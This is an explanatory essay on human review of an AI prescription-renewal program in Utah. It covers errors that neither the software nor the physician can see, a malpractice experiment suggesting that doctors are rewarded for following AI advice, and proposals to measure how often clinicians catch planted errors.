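Some mistakes may be invisible to both the AI and the reviewer. According to a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reported by Nonalgorithmic, some of the medicines Doctronic renews require blood tests, and public materials do not show that the system can see the results. The critique adds that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a patient whose blood pressure has risen on venlafaxine since the last appointment may feel well, answer every question honestly and get a renewal. A physician who reads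 the same answers will probably approve it too.

The state might not hear of the harm either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) requires Doctronic to report complaints and any bad outcomes it learns of. If the patient has a stroke and the hospital never contacts the company, people might not connect the stroke to the renewal.

Federal rules add little protection for now. The FDA's exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a program that advises patients directly can still count as a medical device. But *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in Utah.

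### What liability encourages

Clinicians deciding whether to follow a recommendation may also consider the risk of a lawsuit. Some legal scholars have argued that malpractice law discourages doctors from following AI when it departs from standard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The US adults stood in for jurors, and the German physicians for the court-appointed experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases in Germany.

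Each participant read one of four versions of a case about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, her physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and Ella was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose Ella received.

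| Dose and AI recommendation | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint that its other figures allow us to correct.

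When the AI recommended the standard dose, rejecting it lowered the physician's rating by between 0.5 and 0.7 points in each group. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, ratings did not differ significantly between accepting and rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues call those two ratings equivalent, but they defined equivalence loosely, as a gap of less than half a standard deviation. For US adults that is about 0.8 points, which is more than the penalty they found for rejecting standard advice. The US data rule out a gap that large, but among German physicians, accepting the nonstandard advice could still be rated up to 0.67 points higher than rejecting it.

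In every group, the physician's average rating for a given dose was higher when the AI had recommended that dose, though not all of these differences were significant. Accepting the advice never significantly lowered the rating, but rejecting it sometimes did. A doctor who is unsure and worried about being sued therefore has a reason to accept the advice. Tacconelli and colleagues see the result as encouraging for the use of AI in medicine, because malpractice law need not hinder it. But the same incentive could weaken oversight, which depends on doctors being willing to reject advice.

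The incentive to follow the software's advice may be strongest when its errors are hardest to notice. Venlafaxine is a normal choice after a failed SSRI, so a doctor who rejects it because of a patient's heart disease may seem to depart from both the software and ordinary practice. The comparison with Ella's case is imperfect because this doctor would probably prescribe another accepted antidepressant, while Ella's physician gave a nonstandard dose. The experiment also did not vary whether the physician had recorded a good reason for rejecting the advice, which could matter a great deal in court. Participants individually rated a short case rather than reaching a verdict, and all the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so they generally considered even the least favored decision fairly reasonable.

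### What review can still do

The experiments may underestimate clinicians in some ways. The one-in-three error rate in the antidepressant experiment was artificial, and its participants could not examine or question a patient. A doctor with a patient in the room can measure blood pressure, and the patient may mention a heart problem missing from the record. Alan Smith, a family doctor and the head of Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' health or circumstances have often changed by the time he sees them again six months later.

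But a realistic error rate could also make review less effective. A doctor who has seen 200 sensible recommendations in a row may not look closely at the next one. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

Imperfect review can be much better than none. If a tool recommends a dangerous drug for 100 patients and their doctors stop half of those prescriptions, 50 patients avoid the drug. The case against relying on review is strongest when a company or hospital uses review as a reason not to fix known faults in the tool.

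Besides checking for a model's errors, clinicians explain the options, find out which side effects the patient can live with, and notice problems that nobody asked the software about. They are also answerable for the result. According to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* critique, when a physician wrongly renews a drug, responsibility falls on a named person with a license and an insurer, but when the renewal is automated, responsibility is divided among the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms.

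Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, although the company has malpractice insurance and Utah's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable. She considers most of the program's 190 medicines low risk but warns that such programs tend to expand.

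Accountability is a good reason to keep a clinician in charge, but it does not make the clinician better at spotting a wrong drug. It can also be unfair, because the clinician may take the blame for an error that most colleagues would have missed.

### Testing the clinician and the tool together

A hospital does not have to guess how well its clinicians will catch a tool's mistakes. It can measure this before any patient is involved, by having the clinicians who will use the tool treat invented patients with the real software. A useful test would:

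- give each clinician some cases with the tool and some without it
- put the important facts in a medical record of normal length, not a short paragraph
- plant several kinds of errors, including ordinary-looking drugs that are wrong for the patient and lists that ignore a missing test result
- measure how often clinicians reject wrong and correct recommendations, and how good their final prescriptions are
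- count dangerous prescriptions separately, so that many small improvements cannot hide them

The hospital could then require that clinicians prescribe better with the tool than without it, and that they do not write more dangerous prescriptions.

To estimate a catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians notice) of around 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs to plant about 250 errors among the recommendations they review. If only one recommendation in 50 were wrong, as might happen with a good tool, clinicians would have to review 12,500 cases. The hospital would therefore have to plant errors much more often than they occur in practice, which could make clinicians more watchful than usual. One way to check for this is to give different groups of clinicians different error rates and see whether the catch rate falls as errors become rarer.

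Testing how often reviewers catch errors is easier in programs like Utah's, because a physician who reviews renewals on a screen never meets the patient. The company could mix invented requests into the real ones and block them before they reach a pharmacy. Reviewers would know this was happening, but not which requests were invented. If reviewers caught around 80% of errors, a hundred planted errors spread over several months would be enough to measure that rate to within about eight points. Utah could have asked for such a test during the first phase, and it would have made the agreement rates far more informative.

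Once the tool is in use, the hospital has to keep checking, because the software, the patients and the clinicians' habits all change. Pharmacists could review a random sample of cases blind, as they would in a trial. The hospital could search its records for strokes, overdoses and other harms instead of waiting for complaints. It could also repeat the simulation after each major update to the model, and decide in advance what results would make it switch the tool off.

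If clinicians keep missing the same error in these tests, more training may be the wrong response. Developers could instead have the software remove venlafaxine from the list, or show a warning, whenever the record mentions hypertensive heart disease. FDA's examples of software that can qualify for the exemption already include warnings about conflicts between a drug and a patient's illness. This rule still fails if the diagnosis is missing from the record, so the doctor would have to ask about heart disease and measure blood pressure.
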